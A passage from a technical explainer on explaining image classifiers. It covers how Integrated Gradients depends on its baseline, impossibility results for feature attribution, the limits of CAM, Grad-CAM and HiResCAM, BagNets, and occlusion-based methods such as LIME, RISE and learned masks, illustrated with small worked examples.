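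It also warns against choosing a baseline because its map looks the most sensible. In one experiment, the brightness of the top left corner revealed each handwritten digit's class, and the network relied heavily on this spurious cue. Integrated Gradients, averaged over training images as baselines, highlighted the corner. A simple edge detector highlighted the digit, which looks like a better explanation but doesn't show what the network relied on.

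Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed how easily a baseline can change its meaning. They trained a small network without convolutions on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Then they subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that black became −1 and white became 0, and adjusted the biases in the first layer to compensate. If m is the shift, a unit's input stays exactly the same:

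$$
w^T(x + m) + (b - w^T m) = w^T x + b
$$

The two networks differ only in these biases. They give every digit the same scores, and their plain gradients are identical. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline each gave different maps for the two networks. With a baseline set to the darkest value in the data, Integrated Gradients gave the same map for both.

That baseline also failed with other shifts. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern to every image, the pattern appeared in the maps. They also made a shift from a hand-drawn cat, changing each pixel value by at most 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The Integrated Gradients maps for a digit then showed a cat, although the network had compensated for the shift and its scores hadn't changed.

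They concluded that attributions should not change under transformations that leave the predictions unchanged. One can object that their experiment also changed the picture the digit was compared with, because an all-zero image is black in the first encoding and white in the second. If the baseline shifts with the image, $x - x'$ and every gradient along the path stay the same. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* lists this property among the axioms as affine scale invariance. Shrikumar and colleagues also treat the baseline as part of the question, and advise users to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

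The objection is mathematically correct and shows that Integrated Gradients is not logically inconsistent. The practical danger remains, because people often leave the baseline at zero without checking which image that represents. If software subtracts the average colour from every image first, an all-zero baseline represents the average colour instead of black. A heatmap without a stated baseline is therefore hard to interpret.

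### What attributions cannot guarantee

People often use attributions to predict what the network would do if a pixel changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that complete and linear methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, give no general guarantee for such predictions (*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, preprint 2022, published in PNAS 2024).

Suppose someone wants to know whether a network ignores small changes to a watermark pixel or responds to them. They see only the attribution and follow some rule for deciding between the two. Specificity is the probability that the rule is right when the network ignores the changes. Sensitivity is the probability that it is right when the network responds. In both cases, what counts is the network on which the rule does worst. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "responds" gives a specificity of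 0 and a sensitivity of 1. The two add up to 1 for any kind of guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no rule based on the attributions can do better:

$$
\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}
$$

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The method is complete. It is also linear, which here means that if the score is a sum of separate functions of single pixels, each pixel's attribution depends only on its own function.
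- The baseline lies at least partly outside the range of small changes in question. A black baseline meets this condition unless the pixel is almost black already.
- The possible networks include functions with any chosen behaviour near the image and a few straight pieces further away. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

A single pixel is enough to show how the proof works. Let its value be 0.8 in the image and 0 in the baseline, and consider changes of up to 0.1. Here are four invented networks:

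| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 0.7 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 0.9 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

With only one pixel, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at 0.8 minus the output at 0. Slightly brightening the pixel raises A's output, leaves B's unchanged and lowers C's, but all three get an attribution of 0.5. D behaves exactly like A near the image but gets zero. Linearity extends the argument to larger images, because the same four functions can describe networks that ignore all but one pixel. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such networks exist for any pair of behaviours and any attribution.

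So a positive attribution doesn't imply that brightening the pixel would raise the score, and an attribution of zero doesn't imply that the network ignores the pixel. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the treatment's estimated benefit. Network D is a counterexample to that kind of inference.

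The plain gradient does better on this task. At 0.8, it is 1 for A, 0 for B, −1 for C and 1 for D. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for small enough changes, a rule based on the gradient can determine perfectly whether the output responds noticeably. This follows almost directly from the definition of a gradient, and it doesn't extend to larger changes. Integrated Gradients fails even for the smallest changes because it also depends on what the network does far from the image.

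The theorem concerns the worst case, and networks trained on real data might behave better than C and D. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets: handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and picked 20 examples. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. Then they checked how well attributions predicted whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

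SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all of these tests. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (a method that fits a simple model around one example) did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but on the images every method did about as well as guessing.

In the image experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues treated each pixel as a feature and sampled only ten per test to save computation. People usually read a heatmap by its bright regions, and changing one pixel in a photograph rarely matters much, so a method could fail this test and still show correctly which region matters. The theorem also covers groups of pixels, so heatmap regions have no general guarantee either, but the experiment doesn't show how often such regions mislead in practice.

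Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then testing the network directly. To find out whether a network responds to a watermark, for instance, one can change the watermark many times and record the scores. This works if there is a known limit on how steeply the score can change, because otherwise random samples could miss a response confined to a very narrow range of pixel values. For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the networks whose output changes by over 1% when the pixel values change by 5%, with no false alarms. That is feasible, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so for larger areas one has to choose which changes to try.

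### Rankings that change with retraining

A related problem arises when several features carry the same information. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal, one network may learn to use the first and another the second, with the same accuracy. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such features can be at once faithful to each network, stable under retraining, and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every feature above or below every other, not that the attributions add up to the score.

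The proof assumes that training can produce some networks that rely more on one feature and others that rely more on another. A stable ranking puts the same feature first every time, so it is wrong about every network that relies more on the other feature. Caraker and colleagues verified the proof in Lean, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument. They also surveyed 77 public datasets and found that rankings changed with retraining in 68% of them. They suggest averaging over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when the average cannot separate two features.

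Their evidence comes mainly from tabular data, and their rankings describe a feature's importance to a whole model, not to one image. The result doesn't rule out an accurate heatmap for one photograph and one network. But because pixels are highly correlated, it does give a reason not to assume that the brightest pixels reveal something about the subject itself, such as where a disease shows. Another equally accurate network trained on the same scans might rank the pixels differently. Averaging across networks doesn't help someone who needs to explain one particular network's decision.

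### Crediting sets of pixels

Interactions between pixels were what the equal split concealed, and one can measure them directly. For two pixels, the Harsanyi dividend is what the pair contributes beyond the separate contributions of its members:

$$
d = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)
$$

The interaction between the two pixels is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the network in which either pixel is enough, 0 for the average, and 1 for the network that needs both. It therefore distinguishes the three networks, even though their pixel attributions are identical.

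An image has an enormous number of possible pixel sets, so *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) searches for promising ones. It starts from a pixel with a high attribution from Integrated Gradients and finds the pixels that interact with it by using second derivatives, which measure how changing one pixel alters the effect of another. It merges these pixels into sets of up to 2,000 for ImageNet photographs, preferably within one region drawn by a segmentation program, and gives each set a single score. By default, the heatmap combines five sets.

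Mehrotra and colleagues compared the maps by how much accuracy fell when they replaced the highest-scoring pixels. A higher number is better:

| Network, tested on ImageNet | Integrated Gradients | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

On photographs of bird species, the gains were much smaller (0.02 to 0.05). On ImageNet, three of the four networks had nearly the same results without the segmentation program, so segmentation was not the main reason for the improvement there. For the fourth, ResNet-101, the result without segmentation was 0.18, below that of Integrated Gradients.

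Second derivatives have the same weakness as first derivatives where the network saturates. When both pixels of the two-pixel network are white, all second derivatives are zero, although the pixels interact strongly. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore use second derivatives only to find the sets of pixels, and then score each set along a path from a baseline. The scores can't be negative, because the method takes the absolute value of each slope. A high score can show that a set of pixels matters as a group, but not whether its dividend is −1 or 1, so we still can't tell whether the network needed both of the dog's ears or just one.

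## Class activation maps and how far their locations can be trusted

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values divide a class score among individual pixels. Class activation maps instead score positions in the last feature maps. These positions are far fewer than the pixels, often a 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 grid, so the heatmaps are coarse but don't have the speckle of gradient maps. Software stretches the small map over the photograph, on the assumption that each position reflects the pixels directly beneath it.

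### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping, or CAM, for networks that end in a particular way. Such a network averages each of its last feature maps over all positions, and the class score is a weighted sum of these averages. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the response of feature map k in row i and column j, Z the number of positions, and $w_k^c$ the weight of map k for class c. Without a bias, the score is

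$$
S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \underbrace{\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}}_{\text{CAM}}
$$

The order of the two sums doesn't matter because the network only adds and multiplies by fixed weights after the last feature maps. The average of the CAM values equals the class score, so each value divided by Z is one position's exact contribution to that score. In one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlights the flat lower part.

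Many networks of the time ended in several fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every number from the layer before. Zhou and colleagues replaced these layers with an average of each feature map and retrained the networks. The share of ImageNet photographs whose correct class was not among the five highest-scoring classes rose from 11.4% to 12.2% for a VGG network, and from 19.5% to 26.3% for AlexNet. Adding two convolutional layers lowered AlexNet's figure to 20.9%.

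They also used the maps to draw boxes around objects. With some tuned rules for choosing the boxes, the error rate on ImageNet's localisation test was 37.1%, compared with 46.4% for the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues. CAM came close to the 34.2% error rate of an AlexNet trained with object locations, even though it had no such training.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to rebuild the network. Their method computes the derivative of the class score with respect to every response in the last feature maps. It averages these derivatives over each map to get one weight per map, and then adds up the weighted maps:

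$$
\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad
L^c = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)
$$

In a network that averages each feature map, every derivative for map k equals $w_k^c / Z$. Grad-CAM then gives the same map as CAM, apart from a constant factor and the final ReLU. The backward pass stops at the last feature maps, so it avoids most of the noise that max pooling and large filter steps add on the way to the pixels.

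Selvaraju and colleagues added the final ReLU so that the map shows only what raises the class score, and argue that positions with negative values probably belong to other classes. Without the ReLU, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class and located objects less accurately.

For VGG-16, the Grad-CAM map has 14 × 14 values, while the image has 224 × 224 pixels. Bilinear interpolation enlarges the map by filling in the pixels between the centres of neighbouring positions with weighted averages. The soft, rounded edges of a Grad-CAM spot therefore come from the enlargement, not the network. Software usually also divides the map by its highest value, so the brightest point is always 1.

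Grad-CAM works for any output that has a gradient. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a network that answers questions about photographs, and asked the network what colour a fire hydrant was. The map for "red" highlighted the red lower part, and the map for "yellow" highlighted the yellow cap.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness by covering patches of 2,510 photographs and measuring how the class score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the Grad-CAM values was 0.254, compared with 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful, but a correlation of 0.254 is weak.

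### A bright corner and a score of zero

The ReLU and the rescaling can hide important information. Suppose a network has two feature maps with 2 × 2 positions:

$$
A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}
\qquad
A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}
$$

The network averages each map and multiplies the averages by class weights of 2 and −4. The averages are 1 and 0.5, so the class score is 2 × 1 − 4 × 0.5 = 0. Each map has four positions, so the Grad-CAM weights are 2/4 = 0.5 and −4/4 = −1. The calculation then continues like this:

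$$
0.5 A^1 - A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}
\;\xrightarrow{\text{ReLU}}\;
\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}
\;\xrightarrow{\text{rescaling}}\;
\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}
$$

The heatmap has a bright spot in the top left corner, where there is evidence for the class, but equally strong evidence against the class in the opposite corner cancels it out. If the second feature map were empty, the score would be 2 and the heatmap would look the same. It would also look the same if the only response were 0.04 instead of 4, because rescaling removes any difference in size.

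As a partial remedy, Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradient to produce a second map, which shows the evidence against a class. In this example, that evidence is a bright spot in the bottom right corner, which anyone who sees only the usual map will miss.

A demonstration by Selvaraju and colleagues shows how little a bright area reveals about the strength of the evidence. They made an adversarial version of a photograph of a dog and a cat, for which VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They present this as robustness to adversarial changes, and it is useful for finding the dog, but the map doesn't show that the network had practically ruled out "boxer".

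### Guided Grad-CAM

A Grad-CAM map may show that a cat matters for "tiger cat" without showing whether the stripes do. To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the enlarged map, pixel by pixel, by the map from guided backpropagation. Here is the calculation for three pixels with invented values:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, enlarged | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
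| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

Pixel 3 has the strongest fine detail but disappears because it lies outside the Grad-CAM region. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the product for "tiger cat" shows the cat's stripes, ears and eyes and leaves out the dog. Forty-three people were asked which of two objects in a photograph a map depicted. They were right in 61% of cases with the product and 44% with guided backpropagation alone.

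Grad-CAM selects the region for the chosen class, but the fine detail comes from guided backpropagation and has the weakness described earlier. Sharp stripes in the combined image therefore don't show that the network used stripes.

### One weight for the whole map

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight. This is correct for networks that average their feature maps, because they treat all positions alike. A fully connected layer can give each position a different weight. Here is an example with one feature map A and the weights W that connect its four positions to the class score:

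$$
A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}
\qquad
W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}
$$

The score is 12 + 0 + 0 − 4 = 8. Grad-CAM averages the four weights to 0.5 and multiplies the whole feature map by that average. Three corners therefore get the same value of 2, even though the top left corner raised the score by 12, the top right corner had no effect, and the bottom right corner lowered the score by 4.

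Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, leave out the averaging. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each response by its own derivative and adds up the results over all feature maps:

$$
H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \, A^k_{ij}
$$

In the example, this gives 12, 0, 0 and −4, which add up to the score. Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM gives the true contribution of every position if the network has exactly one fully connected layer after its last feature maps. With several such layers, neither method has this guarantee. In networks that average their feature maps, such as standard ResNets, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all give the same heatmap. HiResCAM heatmaps usually leave out negative values too, so they don't show evidence against a class.

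Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the effect of using a single weight per map in a realistic network. In a version of VGG-16, they permanently set to zero all the weights that connect the bottom nine rows of its 14 × 14 feature maps to the later layers, so the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, cannot affect any class score. After training on ImageNet, the network ranked the correct class in its top five for 87.0% of the photographs, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the blind area.

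They then made 200 pictures with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blind part. For each heatmap, they divided the norm of the blind part (the square root of the sum of its squared values) by the norm of the whole map. A faithful map would score 0%, and a map with the same value everywhere would score 49%. Grad-CAM scored about 22%, and six related methods scored between 18.5% and 56%. Some of these methods measure how each feature map affects the output instead of using gradients, but they have the same problem because they also give each feature map a single weight.

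Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that the problem occurs in a small network with random weights that doesn't use the lower half of the image. With more than 20 filters, the average Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image isn't black, including in the lower half. Before the ReLU, the value at such a position is as likely to be negative as positive. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the average is positive.

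The result shows that a bright region in a Grad-CAM map does not prove that the network used that region, at least when the network has fully connected layers. The 22% is not an estimate for ordinary photographs, because an animal was deliberately placed in the blind area of each picture.

A more faithful map may also look worse. Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on 1,449 photographs, using a variant of ResNet-34 that doesn't average its feature maps. Grad-CAM's highlighted areas overlapped slightly more with the objects (31.8%, compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM), and for most classes people judged them larger, smoother and more focused on the object. Draelos and Carin argue that such results must not count in favour of an explanation method. If a network recognises trains by the tracks, a faithful map highlights the tracks and overlaps poorly with the train.

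### What lies beneath a position

HiResCAM can assign the right contribution to each position in the feature maps, but the enlarged heatmap can still be misleading about where the evidence is in the photograph. In VGG-16, each position covers 16 × 16 pixels of the enlarged map but has a receptive field of 196 × 196 pixels, which is most of the image. The evidence behind a bright position could be anywhere in that area.

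HiResCAM scored a perfect 0% on the network with the blind area because the derivatives for the bottom nine rows of the feature maps are all zero. But these rows cover 61% of the enlarged heatmap, while the network is blind to only 24% of the image. The remaining 37% can affect the class score through the receptive fields of the upper rows, yet HiResCAM always leaves it dark. If the decisive evidence were in that strip, the heatmap would highlight an area above it.

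A large receptive field makes such displacement possible but does not guarantee it. Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, looked for it in trained networks. They picked one position in a 7 × 7 feature map and changed the image in many small steps to push the responses at that position towards zero. The pixels that changed most show which part of the image influences those responses.

For a photograph of a bear, some positions in a ResNet-101's feature map depended on a small area such as an ear, while others depended on large parts of the body and the background. Zhang and Günther repeated the test on a face with three face recognition networks of different depths. In the shallowest network, positions mostly matched the pixels beneath them. In the two deeper networks, positions at the top of the feature map depended on the centre of the face.

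Zhang and Günther conclude that CAM-based methods are unreliable in deep networks, but their published examples are one photograph and one face, too few to show how often or how far positions are displaced. The test also finds the pixels that most easily remove a response, which are not necessarily the ones that produced it. CAM located objects nearly as well as an AlexNet trained for the task, which it could not have done if its positions were usually far from their evidence. It seems safest to treat a CAM-type heatmap as a rough guide to where an object is, and not to draw conclusions from its exact borders or from a bright spot beside the object.

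FAME can also explain a class score directly by changing the image to lower that score and recording the changed pixels. This avoids the enlargement, but it takes up to 500 steps per image.

Grad-CAM is still commonly used. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, used it to check that a small network for phones relies on the signer's hand rather than the background. They supported the maps with the weight randomisation test and by deleting and inserting the highlighted pixels. The randomisation test cannot detect a displaced map, because such a map also depends on the weights. Deleting pixels is a better check on location because it changes the photograph itself.

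The network recognised 96.4% of the signs, but only 85.2% when the test images came from people who were not in the training images. Part of what it learned may therefore have been specific to particular people's hands. Even a correctly placed heatmap would not show whether the network relied on the position of the fingers or on the look of a familiar hand, because it would highlight the hand in both cases.

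### BagNets

Another solution is to build a network in which the location assumption is true. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, took a ResNet-50 and replaced most of its 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which don't enlarge the receptive field. In the resulting BagNets, each position of the last feature maps depends on a patch of at most 9 × 9, 17 × 17 or 33 × 33 pixels. The network calculates a score $s_c(p)$ for every patch p and averages these over all N patches:

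$$
S_c = \frac{1}{N} \sum_p s_c(p)
$$

This is the same calculation as in CAM, but with small receptive fields. The class score depends only on the patch scores shown in the heatmap, and each patch score depends only on its own patch. The heatmap therefore locates the evidence to within the width of a patch.

The formula also means that each patch contributes to the score independently of the others. If a dog's two ears are too far apart to share a patch, each adds a fixed amount, whether or not the other is there. So a BagNet can't raise the score only when both ears are present, or raise it as much for one ear as for two. It also ignores how the patches are arranged. Brendel and Bethge point out that five separate wheels would be stronger evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

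This restriction reduces accuracy somewhat. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet photographs for which the correct class was among the five highest scores. The figures for the smallest patches and for ResNet-50 come from Geirhos and colleagues, who used a BagNet as their small-field network.

| Network | Patch size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 9 × 9 | 70.0% |
| BagNet | 17 × 17 | 80.5% |
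| BagNet | 33 × 33 | 87.6% |
| VGG-16 | – | 90.1% |
| ResNet-50 | – | 92.9% |

With patches of 17 × 17 pixels, a BagNet is about as accurate as AlexNet. With 33 × 33 pixels, it is 2.5 percentage points behind VGG-16 and 5.3 behind ResNet-50. BagNets are also slower than ResNet-50, processing about 155 images per second compared with 570, because they shrink their feature maps less.

Brendel and Bethge looked at the patches with the highest scores for each class. Many of the patches for the tench, a large fish, showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers like to be photographed holding up their catch. A BagNet and VGG-16 both misclassified a photograph of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple, and the patches with the most evidence for the apple showed the edges of green cucumber pieces. In both cases a person can make a good guess at what the network responded to, because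 a small patch contains few candidates. They can't be certain, because a patch's score comes from a deep network that could be responding to the colour, the edges or something less visible.

BagNet heatmaps may also help explain other networks. Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 highest-scoring squares of 8 × 8 pixels in each image and measured the probability that ResNet-50 still gave its leading class. It fell to between 0.26 and 0.29 when BagNet heatmaps were used to choose the squares, and to 0.49 when Integrated Gradients computed on ResNet-50 itself was used. Both networks evidently rely on many of the same places. But ResNet-50 can also combine information from distant parts of the image, which a BagNet heatmap cannot show.

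The restriction should matter less for tasks that need only small details. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, trained a BagNet to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that causes tiny lesions in the retina. They added a penalty that pushes most patch scores towards zero. The BagNet classified 90.6% of the test images correctly, and a ResNet-50 classified 91.4% correctly. On ten datasets from other sources, each network was more accurate on five.

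Djoumessi and colleagues describe the performance as comparable, but the gap is clearer on another of their measures, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a healthy one. This was 0.904 for the BagNet and 0.935 for ResNet-50, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. However, 94% of the patches that the BagNet highlighted contained a lesion that ophthalmologists had marked, compared with 66% for guided backpropagation on ResNet-50. The two methods were applied to different networks, so part of this difference may come from what the networks rely on.

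Neural networks can tell from a photograph of the retina whether it belongs to a man or a woman, which ophthalmologists had thought hardly possible. In *Interpretable gender classification from retinal fundus images using BagNets*, Ilanchezian, Kobak and colleagues (2021) found that a BagNet did this as well as Inception-v3, so small patches contain enough information for the task. Patches from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, mostly counted as evidence for "male", and patches from the macula, the area of sharpest vision, mostly for "female". Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest that these places differ slightly in structure between men and women, but they could not say how.

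## Covering parts of the image, to explain and to score explanations

A direct way to test whether a network relies on a dog's ears is to cover the ears and run the network again. Most methods that do this need only the network's output, so they also work when the weights are secret. Researchers also cover parts of images to score the heatmaps that other methods produce, as in several of the tests described earlier.

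### From grey squares to learned masks

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. This method, called occlusion, gives a heatmap showing where the square lowers the probability most. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". The strongest response inside a network may not be to the evidence that matters most for its output. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel.

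The number of network runs depends on the step size. A 64-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time has 21 × 21 = 441 positions in a 224-pixel image, and each position takes one run.

LIME covers irregular segments instead of squares. A separate program first divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and LIME then turns random sets of these segments grey. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes how it fits a weighted sum to the results:

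$$
\min_w \sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(p_c(z) - w \cdot z\big)^2
$$

Here z lists which segments are visible (1) or grey (0), and $p_c(z)$ is the class probability for that version of the image. The factor π(z) gives more influence to versions close to the original. The fitted weights w are the attributions, and the explanation keeps only the ten most useful segments. Kernel SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, uses a similar regression with a different π. In one example, the Inception network classified an acoustic guitar as an electric one, and the explanation highlighted the fretboard. Each explanation for this network took about ten minutes.

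LIME can't divide a segment, so its explanation depends on the program that draws the segments. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) calls the choice of segmentation algorithm crucial and notes that the software uses Quick-Shift by default. Some evidence doesn't lie in any segment. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a network labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", the presence or absence of segments can't explain why.

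RISE needs no segments. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, start from a grid of 7 × 7 cells and switch each cell on or off at random. They enlarge the grid to the size of the image with soft edges, shift it by a random amount and multiply the image by it, which darkens about half of the picture. After N such masks $M_n$, the attribution of pixel i is

$$
R_i = \frac{1}{0.5\,N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} p_c(x \odot M_n)\, M_n(i)
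$$

RISE, a method by Petsiuk and colleagues, estimates the average class probability when pixel i is visible, using 4,000 masks per image for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. In a photograph of several sheep, ResNet-50 also detected a cow, and the importance map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

Cell size limits the map's detail. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, found that large cells give stable but imprecise maps. Grids finer than about 12 × 12 needed more than 10,000 masks to avoid noisy maps. Small cells are also less likely to cover or reveal a whole feature, such as an ear, at once.

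Instead of trying masks at random, Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for the best one. Each pixel has a mask value $m_i$ between 0 (strongly blurred) and 1 (unchanged), and gradient descent looks for the smallest blurred area that removes the class:

$$
\min_m \;\lambda \sum_i (1 - m_i) + p_c\big(\Phi(x, m)\big)
$$

Φ(x, m) is the partly blurred image, and λ sets the penalty for blurring more of it. The search takes 300 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass, so the method needs access to the network's gradients. Fong and Vedaldi used the masks to compare parts of animals in 3,558 photographs of 76 classes. In every class, the masks covered the eyes more heavily than the feet on average.

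### Necessary and sufficient evidence

Occluding one pixel at a time assigns no importance to either pixel in the two-pixel network. When both pixels are white, covering either one in black leaves the output at 1, and covering both lowers it to 0. Either pixel is therefore sufficient to keep the output at 1, but neither is necessary.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, express both properties as numbers. For a set S of image regions,

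$$
\text{sufficiency}(S) = p_c(\text{only } S \text{ visible}), \qquad
\text{necessity}(S) = 1 - p_c(\text{only } S \text{ covered})
$$

These numbers distinguish the three small networks to which Integrated Gradients and Shapley values gave identical attributions. The table shows the results for one of two white pixels, with black as the cover:

| Network | Necessity | Sufficiency | LIME weight | RISE value above that of an ignored pixel |
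|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either pixel is enough | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two pixels | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Both pixels are necessary | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The LIME column assumes that all four possible masks count equally and that the weighted sum includes a constant. Each weight is then the average of necessity and sufficiency, so it can't distinguish the networks. In practice, LIME gives more influence to images with little covered, which shifts its weights towards necessity. With RISE, a third pixel that had no effect in the first network would still get a value of 0.75, the average output over all masks, so only differences between RISE values are informative.

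Occlusion tests whether the network needs each patch, one patch at a time. If either of a dog's ears is enough for the network to classify it, a square that covers one ear changes nothing, and both ears stay dark in the heatmap. Learned masks avoid this because they can cover both ears at once. Fong and Vedaldi call their search for the smallest damaging area the deletion game. They also describe a preservation game, which looks for the smallest area that keeps the class probability high. On the two-pixel network, the deletion game would cover both pixels, and the preservation game would keep just one, which could be either. So a preservation map that shows only a dog's left ear doesn't imply that the network didn't use the right one.

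### What to put in the hole

All these methods must replace the covered pixels with something, and the replacement is also an input to the network. In the two-pixel network, covering both pixels with mid-grey (0.5) instead of black leaves the output at 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so with this cover the pixels aren't necessary, either individually or together.

Covering part of an image can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background might look like a balloon to a classifier. Blurring creates fewer sharp edges but removes less evidence, and they note that a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

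Learned masks make this problem worse because the search looks for covers that lower the probability. In early versions, Fong and Vedaldi found that one mask added swirls along the rim of a cup, and another added sharp shapes to the sky instead of covering the pole that the network had recognised. They reduced the effect by learning a coarse mask of 28 × 28 values, penalising abrupt changes in it and shifting it slightly at random during the search.

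*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain and colleagues, 2022) examines how ordinary covers, such as black pixels, affect a classifier. The covers push its outputs towards unrelated classes, disrupt individual predictions and interfere with its use of the parts that are still visible. The last effect is a particular problem for attribution, because when a dog's ear is covered, part of the drop in the score may come from the classifier responding less well to the rest of the dog. Jain and colleagues found that this bias made LIME's explanations inconsistent and indistinguishable from random ones.

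Using vision transformers, which can run with some image patches left out, reduced the bias considerably. An ordinary convolutional network can't leave patches out, because its filters need a number at every position.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues also proposed two scores that are now standard for testing heatmaps. The deletion test covers pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and records the class probability after each step. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and reveals pixels in the same order. Each test's score is the area under the curve of these probabilities, which is roughly their average over all steps. A good map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

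Take an invented image with four regions: a left ear, a right ear, grass and sky. One heatmap ranks the two ears first. A worse one ranks the left ear first and the right ear last, after the grass and the sky. The table lists the probability after each of the four steps, with the average in bold:

| Network | Heatmap | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either ear is enough | Both ears first | 1, 0, 0, 0: **0.25** | 1, 1, 1, 1: **1** |
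| Either ear is enough | Right ear last | 1, 1, 1, 0: **0.75** | 1, 1, 1, 1: **1** |
| Both ears are necessary | Both ears first | 0, 0, 0, 0: **0** | 0, 1, 1, 1: **0.75** |
| Both ears are necessary | Right ear last | 0, 0, 0, 0: **0** | 0, 0, 0, 1: **0.25** |

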